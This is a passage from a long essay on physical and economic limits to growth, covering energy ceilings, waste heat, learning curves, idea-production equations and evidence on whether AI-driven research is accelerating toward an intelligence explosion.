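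Other catastrophes don't depend on any future invention. Nine countries already have a total of about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and a war could begin with a deliberate attack or a false alarm. Natural diseases have also killed large numbers of people. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in about five years in the fourteenth century. Ships and trains were the only technology that helped spread the influenza pandemic that began in 1918. It killed perhaps 50 million people, which was less than 3% of the world's population and well short of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

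Doubts about AI can't reduce the total risk below the risk from these dangers. Suppose that nuclear war, pandemics and other familiar causes have a combined 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of AI. When p is 80% and q is 30%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 28%. If p falls to 10%, the total falls to about 8%, and familiar causes account for most of it.

That example assumes independence for convenience, but the assumption is probably false. A technology powerful enough to be dangerous might also produce a vaccine within weeks of an outbreak, or help an attacker design the virus. If it helps defence more than attack, people who expect technology to stay fairly weak should worry less about superintelligence but somewhat more about the next natural pandemic.

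## What physical limits exclude, and when they bind

Nobody has settled whether physics permits Drexler's assembler, but the limits on other machines, and on growth itself, are often easier to calculate. A physical ceiling is permanent. For example, a power station that runs on heat can convert at most 1 − C/H of it into work, where C and H are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. A rate limit, such as a shortage of turbines, only causes a delay, which in this case ends when factories have made enough of them.

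### How close technologies are to their ceilings

Wind turbines are already fairly close to their physical limit. A turbine can't take all the energy out of the wind, because air that stopped behind the blades would block the air following it. If the turbine slows the wind to a fraction x of its original speed, it captures ½(1 + x)(1 − x²) of the energy in a stream of air as wide as its rotor. This share is greatest when x is one third, at 16/27, or 59.3%, a limit Albert Betz published in 1920. Good turbines now capture 45 to 50% in favourable winds, so even perfect blades would yield only a fifth to a third more.

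Single-junction solar cells, which have one light-absorbing layer, also face a physical limit on their efficiency. Light below a certain energy passes through the layer without producing current, and light above it loses the excess as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the resulting limit in 1961, and for ordinary sunlight it is about 34%. The best silicon cells in laboratories have passed 27%, while most new rooftop panels convert between 20 and 24%. Cells with several layers can exceed the limit because each layer uses a different part of the spectrum.

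Computing has much more room to improve. Erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), switching one logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times as much.

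Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's limit. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times the minimum energy just to hold its value reliably, and even a simple multiplication switches dozens of transistors. Chips also charge the wires between transistors, which probably takes most of the energy. Ho and colleagues combine these energy requirements and estimate that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip when they wrote. The true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. Graphics chips have doubled in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would use up a 200-fold gain by about 2044. Kurzweil expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, so his prediction probably requires a new kind of computer by then.

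This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and 200 times as efficient while the price of electricity stayed the same, the cost of a calculation would fall roughly 2,000-fold and then stop falling.

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) discusses reversible computing, in which a machine can always reconstruct its inputs from its outputs. No known law sets a minimum energy for such calculations. The paper also estimates that ordinary computers would reach Landauer's limit in 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, or in 26 to 103 years if each doubling took 2.7 years. Reversible chips would need a very different design, and Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate.

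| Technology | Physical ceiling | Performance | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | 59.3% of the wind's energy | 45–50% in good conditions | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Single-junction solar cell | About 34% of sunlight | 20–24% in most new panels | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Chips of the present type | About 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per joule | 1.4 × 10¹² (H100) | About 200 times |
| Erasing a bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules per gate switch | 35,000 to 35 million times |

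A technology near its physical limits can still get cheaper and spread. Solar panels fell in price by roughly 90% during the 2010s, while their efficiency rose by only a few percentage points.

### Power, memory and construction

Over the next decade, limits on how fast industry can grow matter much more than the ultimate physical limits on its size. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and the International Energy Agency expected this to more than double by 2030. The sun supplies vastly more energy than that, but new power stations need turbines, transformers and grid connections. In the United States, a typical power project that began operating in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that began operating in 2008.

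Memory chips are another constraint. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its entire memory output for 2026. New factories take years to build. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and planned to start production there in 2027.

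Data centres can be built much faster. The AI company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by using an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines, so it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection. One company can do this while there are spare buildings and turbines, but a whole industry would soon run out of both.

More efficient chips would ease the shortage of power. Crawford calculated that 100 AI assistants for every American would draw about 12 terawatts on H100 chips. At the maximum chip efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, the assistants would need about 58 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of average American electricity use. Physical limits therefore don't rule out Crawford's assistants, but his date of 2037 depends on how quickly companies can improve chips and build power stations.

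None of these shortages is permanent, and high prices encourage suppliers to expand. But if a memory factory takes five years to build, companies can build only two generations in a decade, the second using what they learned from the first. This seriously constrains forecasts of radical change within five to ten years, at least where the change requires a lot of new hardware.

### Robots that build robots

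Some researchers think AI could greatly loosen these rate limits. They describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots run the factories that make robots, so industry can grow without more human workers. They expect it to begin with AI directing people, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold because workers would become twice as productive, firms would be three times better run, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Robots would then take over the manual work, including making more robots. Much later, production might move to tiny, very fast machines, if the objections to molecular nanotechnology prove wrong.

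The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Researchers have used two methods to estimate that the number of self-replicating robots could double in about one year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

One way to estimate how fast industry could double in size is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. The researchers think AI could run the factories two to four times as productively. After allowing for some optimistic assumptions, they estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

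The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. A robot that did the work of a very productive manual worker could pay for itself in about five months. The researchers raise this estimate to between one and two years, partly because robots also need factories and tools. They then reduce it to about a year, because AI would do the thinking that robot makers now pay people to do. They are right to put less weight on this method, because a robot can earn a skilled worker's wage only while such workers are scarce. If a billion robots did the same work, the wage would fall and each robot would take longer to pay for itself.

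The factory method treats a dollar's worth of biscuits like a dollar's worth of machine tools, although a biscuit factory can't make robots. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, and these usually need more equipment for each dollar of value they add. The method also uses prices from an economy that grows by a few percent a year, which gives suppliers time to respond. If the number of robots doubled every year, demand for copper could rise a thousandfold in a decade, and mines often take more than ten years to open. The researchers answer that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes and mined more efficiently. But they did so while the economy grew at about 3% a year, so this is much weaker evidence about growth at 100%.

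The researchers also expect the doubling time to shrink. In many industries, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. From such data, they estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines that copy themselves in days or weeks seem physically possible.

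To estimate how far this could go, the researchers suppose that robots run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and use 100 watts each, like a human body. That would support about 10¹⁴ robots, compared with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers had made so far. Growing from 100,000 to 10¹⁴ takes 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, it would take about six years.

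The six-year figure comes from extending a learning curve across a billionfold increase in production, much further than the data on any industry could justify. The 30-year figure doesn't depend on learning, but it still holds only if nothing in the supply chain, including memory factories, takes longer than a year to double. The estimate of a one-year doubling time is therefore better evidence of what physics allows than of what companies could build soon after AI learned to control robots.

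### Why ordinary growth must end

Much slower growth also meets physical limits if it continues long enough. The astrophysicist Tom Murphy shows this in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy uses 2.3% for the world, because it gives a convenient tenfold increase every century, and starts from 12 terawatts. If everyone relied on solar power, energy use would pass these limits:

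- After 275 years, people would need all the electricity from panels that covered every piece of land and were 20% efficient.
- After 345 years, they would need perfect panels on all the land.
- After 400 years, they would need perfect panels over the oceans too.
- After 1,350 years, they would need the Sun's entire output.
- After 2,450 years, they would need the output of all the stars in the Milky Way.

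The last of these is also impossible because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, too wide for anyone to collect energy from all of it in 2,450 years.

Nuclear fusion would not avoid the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. UC San Diego reports that, in an updated calculation, Murphy finds that continued growth in energy use from 18 terawatts would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in slightly more than 400 years.

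In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate the warming from waste heat as T × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^¼ − 1]. T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight reaching each square metre that faces the Sun (1,360 watts), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (30%). Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added, so waste heat adds little to warming so far.

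Balbi and Lingam consider two danger levels. Rapid warming of about 6°C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Warming of about 42°C could begin a "moist greenhouse", in which the planet loses much of its water. The table applies their formula to today's waste heat and assumes that the energy doesn't come from sunlight.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until 6°C of warming | Years until 42°C of warming |
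|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 620 | About 840 |
| 2.3% | About 270 | About 370 |
| 3% | About 210 | About 280 |
| 30% | About 24 | About 32 |

The last row applies to explosive growth. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use kept pace, waste heat would become dangerous within a generation. Energy use usually grows more slowly than output, which would allow more time, but such growth could not last a century on Earth unless output became almost independent of energy use.

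Greater efficiency would only delay the limit. If people somehow cut waste heat to a tenth for the same energy use, annual growth of 2.3% would cancel the saving in about 100 years. Solar power would also delay the limit, because much of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam find that solar power causes at most about 30% as much warming as the same amount of nuclear power, which at 2.3% growth delays the limit by about 50 years. The robot population described above would use about 20 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by nearly 6°C with nuclear power but by less than 2°C with ideal solar panels.

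Murphy admits in Do the Math that his assumptions are deeply flawed, and says that growth in energy use should slow as population levels off. He wants only to show that this growth can't continue indefinitely, and he succeeds. He also concludes that all economic growth must end, which is harder to establish because a better film or a more effective drug can be worth more without using more energy.

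In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on limited matter instead of energy. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, output would multiply by about 3 × 10⁷⁰. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Even at the speed of light, people could not reach other galaxies in that time to find more atoms.

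Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* discusses some readers' objection that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. Economic value isn't a physical quantity, so no law of nature strictly forbids this. But people would have to value what they got from a single atom more than everything the world now produces, which seems absurd as much because of what humans want as because of physics.

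Karnofsky calculates that physical limits permit another 8,200 years of economic growth at 2% a year, and concludes that we should prepare for stagnation, explosion or collapse. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. An economy could double every year for about 250 years, or every month for about 20. The argument shows that present growth is temporary but gives little reason to expect it to end in our lifetimes.

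### Whether a normal future can last

The blogger Fernando Borretti goes further in *Futurism Is Always Extreme* (2026). He says that thinking rigorously about the future means running a model forward until it stops changing, and he believes it can settle in only two states, "heaven and hell". In the first, uploaded minds live at enormous speed and machines spread through the galaxies, while in the second, civilisation crashes to nothing. He sees a normal future as only a stage on the way to one of them.

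The argument that civilisation won't stay in its normal range forever is stronger than it may seem. Growth like that of the past century can't continue indefinitely, and a civilisation that stopped growing would stay in that range only if it survived every later danger and declined every later opportunity for radical change. If the chance of leaving the range, in either direction, were just 1% per century, the chance of still being in it would be about 37% after 10,000 years and less than 1% after 50,000.

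Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a useful test of Borretti's claim, because he includes two possibilities that Borretti leaves out. He divides long-run futures into four families:

- Extinction: humanity dies out and leaves no successors.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers.
- Plateau: technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level.
- Posthumanity: technological or economic development radically changes the human condition, for example through vastly longer lives.

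Bostrom agrees with much of Borretti's conclusion. He thinks recurrent collapse requires a very particular cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. Each cycle also brings another chance that people will die out or escape the pattern. Unless that chance falls towards zero quickly enough, the pattern will eventually end.

A plateau needs an explanation too, and Bostrom finds the obvious ones weak. He sees no law of nature that forbids a posthuman condition. If people could solve the problem in small steps, its difficulty would only delay them. A barrier would have to block biotechnology, AI and every other route to that condition. People might choose to stop, but the decision would have to apply everywhere and last for tens of thousands of years. He thinks a plateau could last longer than repeated collapse, though, because a stable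 government with powerful surveillance might preserve it.

Borretti asserts, without showing why, that there are only two stable states. An S-curve is a rigorous model, and it levels off at a limit that may be quite ordinary. The chance of leaving a plateau may also fall over time. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in each later one, a civilisation would have about a 98% chance of staying on the plateau forever. Waste heat is a physical reason to expect at least one plateau, in the energy people use on Earth. People could still change radically in other ways, so this isn't quite the plateau Bostrom describes.

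Borretti and Bostrom also consider a very distant future. Borretti says a model like his can predict the order of events but not their dates. Someone can accept that a normal future is unlikely to last 50,000 years and still think a normal future is the most likely one for this century.

### Whether physics also limits catastrophe

Physical limits might make some fears unrealistic, as well as some hopes. Richard Heinberg, a writer on energy and the environment, makes this case in Resilience's *What Futures Are Possible?* (2025). He rejects both utopias with endless energy and dystopias that depend on continued growth. In the film *The Matrix*, machines enslave humanity and use human bodies for power. Heinberg points out that bodies would be a hopelessly inefficient energy source, and that such a world would need many thousands more data centres. He also thinks shortages of energy and water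 will probably prevent AI from taking over the world, or at least from staying in control for long.

He is right about the human batteries, because people must eat more energy than anyone could recover from them. His claim about AI is much weaker, because he gives no calculation and today's demand for electricity depends on how efficient current chips are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature requires intelligence to use as much power as a data centre. Shortages of energy and water could delay a dangerous system or make it easier to notice, but they don't make it impossible.

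Physics excludes some of the most dramatic catastrophes, such as replicators that outweigh the Earth. It also limits how fast any machine can copy itself, because the machine needs time to collect energy and get rid of heat.

Most of the catastrophes people fear would take far less energy and material than a utopia. Abundance means supplying billions of people year after year, whereas a pathogen multiplies using its victims' own cells. Countries have already built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. A limit on total energy use therefore offers almost no protection against a pandemic or a war. Growth in energy use would itself cause a catastrophe if it continued until the planet overheated.

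Physics does not make extinction inevitable either. Bostrom notes that even a disease that killed everyone it infected might spare groups who isolated themselves. Their survival would depend on how well they had prepared and how long the danger lasted, neither of which can be worked out from physical constants.

### What physics forbids, delays and leaves open

Physical limits rule out endless growth in energy use on Earth. Taken literally, Andreessen's wish to drive intelligence and energy to infinity is impossible. Output could grow explosively for a time, but only for a few decades if energy use grew as fast. Kurzweil's accelerating curves must also level off, as he accepts, though switching to reversible computing could postpone that.

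Physical limits don't exclude material comfort for everyone. If eight billion people each used energy at roughly the American rate of 10 kilowatts, the total would be about four times today's, and its waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.05°C. Crawford's future, with ten times today's energy use, would bring about 0.12°C of warming. Even a hundredfold increase would cause only about 1.2°C, or less with solar power. Crawford was right that such limits are far off, though at 2.3% annual growth a hundredfold increase would take only about 200 years. Rate limits delay this abundance, because people still have to build the power stations and factories and make the steel and cement central to Smil's argument.

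No known physical limit rules out ending most disease. Bostrom calculates that people who kept a 20-year-old's risk of death throughout life would live for about a thousand years on average. Treatments that achieved this would need to repair bodies, which already run on modest amounts of energy. Physical limits also don't rule out superintelligence, loss of control or human extinction. The laws of physics allow each of these outcomes to happen this century or never.

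## How far small gains add up

Physical limits leave room for enormous improvements in medicine, computing and energy, but most improvements are small. Optimists expect small gains to build on one another until life is unrecognisable. Some catastrophists expect them to produce dangerous machines in the same way, while gradualists expect many of the gains to fade. Who is right depends on whether the gains multiply, whether they keep coming, and whether they reach a limit.

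### When gains multiply

Ten improvements of 7% nearly double a result, because 1.07 to the tenth power is about 1.97. This works only if each improvement applies to the whole result and doesn't overlap with the others. If a job has ten equal stages and each improvement makes a different stage 7% faster, the whole job gets only 7% faster.

Speeding up one stage of a job can save no more than the time that stage took. If a stage takes a tenth of the total time, making it instantaneous makes the whole job only about 1.11 times as fast, because the other stages still take 90% of the original time. In general, if a stage takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

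Small gains also add up to a large one only if they don't shrink too quickly or run into a limit. If the first improvement is 7% and each later one is half as large as the one before, even an endless series raises the result by less than 15%. Physical limits can stop a series sooner. A wind turbine that captures 47% of the wind's energy has room for three improvements of 7%, but a fourth would take it past the Betz limit of 59.3%.

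Small gains in software have multiplied in the NanoGPT speedrun, where programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. The improvements averaged about 4.4% each, so training would be less than five times as fast if they had added up instead of multiplying. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain.

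### Appliances, farms and airliners

Crawford says that conveniences such as household appliances "compound", and in the Roots of Progress chapter he credits them with helping to change women's role in society. Strictly speaking, most of these gains add rather than multiply, because owning a washing machine doesn't increase the time a vacuum cleaner saves.

Household appliances also saved time more slowly than one might expect. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that as the work became easier, families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes. Women's weekly housework fell by about another twelve hours by 2005, but by then many more women had paid jobs, so appliances don't explain the whole drop. Small gains can still add up to transform ordinary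 life, but here that took most of a century.

Farming combined both kinds of gain. American corn yields rose from about 42 bushels an acre in 1955 to about 179 in 2024. The increase was close to 2 bushels a year throughout, so annual percentage growth fell from nearly 5% to about 1%. Machines also let each worker farm more acres, which multiplied the effect of higher yields on output per worker. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Poor harvests alone now rarely cause famine, but war still does, as it has in Sudan, so Crawford goes slightly too far in crediting centuries of small improvements with eliminating famine.

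Airliner speeds show how quickly a trend can stop. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900 km/h. Airliners still fly at about 900 km/h today. If speeds had kept growing at the same percentage rate after 1958, they would now fly at about 19,000 km/h, two thirds of the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

Faster flight is physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde got 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon of fuel, according to Crawford's figures, while other jets of its time got 33 to 54. Governments also banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom. Speed was therefore limited mainly by cost and noise, which better technology might reduce. Meanwhile, engineers improved airliners in other ways, and new ones burned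 about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968.

### Solar power and the learning curve

Solar panels are the best-known case of small gains compounding. In 1976 a panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 2019 dollars, and by 2019 it cost 38 cents. The price fell through many improvements rather than a single breakthrough, as engineers made the silicon wafers thinner, wasted less material, raised efficiency slightly and built larger factories.

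A learning curve describes this kind of progress with a simple formula:

cost = c × (Q / q)^(−b)

Here c is the cost when total production so far is q, Q is total production at some later date, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, and ten doublings cut it by 89%. The cost of solar panels has fallen by slightly more than 20% per doubling over the long run.

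Under the formula, costs fall by a constant percentage each year only if production grows exponentially. If an industry has made a million panels and goes on making a million a year, its total doubles after one year, again after two more, and again after another four, so each 20% cut in cost takes twice as long as the last.

Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, used learning curves to forecast the cost of a whole energy system. Their method had four main steps:

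- They measured how each technology's cost had changed as production grew, and how much it varied unpredictably from year to year.
- They tested the method on more than 50 technologies by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened next.
- They forecast a range of probable costs for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen), given different rates of construction.
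- They added up the cost of the energy system in three scenarios: a fast transition away from fossil fuels, a slow one and none.

"Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition" found that a fast transition to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping the fossil fuel system, even without counting the benefits to the climate. Fossil fuels don't follow a learning curve. Adjusted for inflation, their prices have gone up and down for more than a century without a lasting fall.

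Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 earlier projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none exceeded 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. At the average projected rate, costs would have fallen 23% over ten years, but they fell 80%. Official forecasts of how much solar capacity would be built were also far too low. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts by 2030, a figure it passed in 2016.

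This is a serious warning to gradualists, because many experts expected slow change and were badly wrong for years. But it doesn't show that learning curves are reliable laws. World solar capacity rose about 18-fold in the 2010s, or slightly more than four doublings. At 20% per doubling, costs should have fallen by about 60%. They fell further, so the learning curve was also too pessimistic, though much less so than the experts. It is also hard to tell whether growing production caused the fall in costs. Production grew exponentially for decades, so a model in which costs fall with time alone fits the past about as well. If that model is right, building more panels would not make them cheaper any sooner.

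Further cuts in the price of solar panels also matter less as other costs make up more of the total. Panels now account for about 10 to 15% of the cost of a typical American home system, so even free panels would lower the cost by only that much. Most of the rest pays for other equipment, labour, permits and finding customers.

### Why steady progress needs more research

The best evidence on how much work it takes to sustain progress comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the paper by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb that includes the Moore's law study described earlier. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, a number they estimate by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

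"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. On these figures, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant, which would mean roughly 200 times as much effort after a century.

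Part of this decline comes from measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300. By 2014, it meant adding billions. Someone who counts added transistors instead will conclude that researchers have become much more productive. Percentages are still the right measure for this question, because optimists want to extrapolate exponential growth.

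As Crawford argues, growth can still accelerate if there are enough researchers with good enough tools. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of tools that helped people build on earlier work without repeating it. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### When feedback makes growth speed up

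Economists describe that race with an idea-production equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, the yearly improvement in A is

L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The number λ (lambda) allows for wasted effort. If λ is less than one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the yearly improvement, perhaps because some of them make the same discovery. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition for growth to speed up follows in a few steps:

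- To get the growth rate, divide the yearly improvement by A. The result is L^λ × A^(−β).
- If effort stays fixed and β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress gradually fades.
- To keep the growth rate constant, effort must grow β/λ times as fast as technology.
- Now suppose technology increases research effort, so that each 1% rise in A raises L by f%. L is then proportional to A^f, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λf − β).
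- If λf is greater than β, growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λf is smaller, growth fades.

Under Moore's law, research effort grew by about 7% a year and chips improved by about 35%, so β/λ was about 0.2. For the American economy the ratio is closer to 3, so each 1% of growth in technology requires about 3% growth in research effort. Population growth supplied the feedback until the demographic transition, and optimists such as Crawford hope AI will now supply it.

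The table shows what happens if ideas get twice as hard to find with each doubling of technology (β and λ are both 1) and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings so far | No feedback (f = 0) | Exactly enough feedback (f = 1) | Strong feedback (f = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

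With strong feedback, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite technology after about 3.4 years. This is the "intelligence explosion" that some people expect from AI. But under the equation, progress could fade even if machines did all the research, if ideas got harder to find faster than the machines improved. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore wrong to argue in 1965 that an explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines.

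A real loop also takes time to go round. By the eleventh doubling, the strong-feedback column requires a new generation of technology within about 11 days, and companies need longer than that to train and test a large AI model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. For example, if each generation took a year but brought a larger percentage gain than the one before, growth would keep accelerating but never become infinite. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the most extreme curve, but not very fast change.

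### How fast AI is improving

Testing whether AI research is speeding up requires a measure of AI capability. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index combining 37 benchmarks into one score. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning (or "thinking") models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while other models gained about 6. From OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose from 137 to 162, or nearly 15 points a year.

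The points on this index are units on an artificial scale, so a straight line can represent exponential growth in what models can do. According to a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, every five points correspond to about one doubling of the length of task that a model can complete. At 14 points a year, task length doubles about every four months. The line has been roughly straight since late 2024, so progress has been rapid but shows no sign of speeding up further.

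Another Epoch AI analysis did find evidence of acceleration. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. This can fit with the straight line since 2024, because a new method can raise the growth rate just once, while continuing feedback would raise it repeatedly.

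METR measures task length by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person, then finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, the best results rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026, which is more than ten doublings in about four years.

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace someone for a day and a half. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. The test also has very few long tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* mentions a complaint that the test relies on just 14 samples, and METR itself attributed the model's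 upper limit of more than 20 hours to limited data. Also, as models complete nearly all the tasks in a test, it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

AI looks less impressive on research tasks inside AI companies. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI published on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models could complete tasks of up to about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from Epoch AI's index, Naam would have expected July's best model to handle tasks of about four hours at that reliability.

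Naam admits that this compares different kinds of tasks. The flat trend could also hide progress, because researchers tend to give better tools harder and vaguer work. The figures are still good evidence that success on tidy tests overstates how much research an AI can do alone, but much weaker evidence about how much it helps a researcher who supervises it.

### How strong the research loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the idea-production equation to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their condition for this is the same as the one above, λf > β, but they work it out from three quantities:

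- The return to research: algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also roughly tripled. This implies that β/λ is about 1, so each doubling makes the next about twice as hard.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability: a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index.
- The effect of capability on research: almost nobody has measured how much each extra point increases research effort.

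Each doubling of efficiency makes the next twice as hard, so 4.5 extra points must at least double research effort to sustain the pace, which works out to about 15% more effort per point. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave little measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At 9%, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last if nothing else grew.

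The fourfold figure is probably too high. It was the median guess of 130 research staff in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers also merged eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but Anthropic admits that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code was as good as before, the increase implies researchers were more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

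Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than 9% and 15% imply. Different beliefs about how much AI raises productivity could explain much of the difference. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were true at Anthropic too, the gain would be only 2 to 4% per point, and the loop would need to be roughly three to seven times as strong.

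The threshold is also uncertain. Two of the researchers who estimated it call the calculation very loose in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each point has been rising too. Early language models were almost useless to researchers even as they improved, while recent ones write most of the code at some companies.

Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why an acceleration might soon stop. AI may improve only some parts of the training process. If two necessary steps each take half the computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room to improve, such as a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. And some algorithms may save computing power only in very large models, so companies would need more chips to benefit from them. However, better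 AI also brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to improve AI further, though this feedback loop is slower.

### New evidence from inside Anthropic

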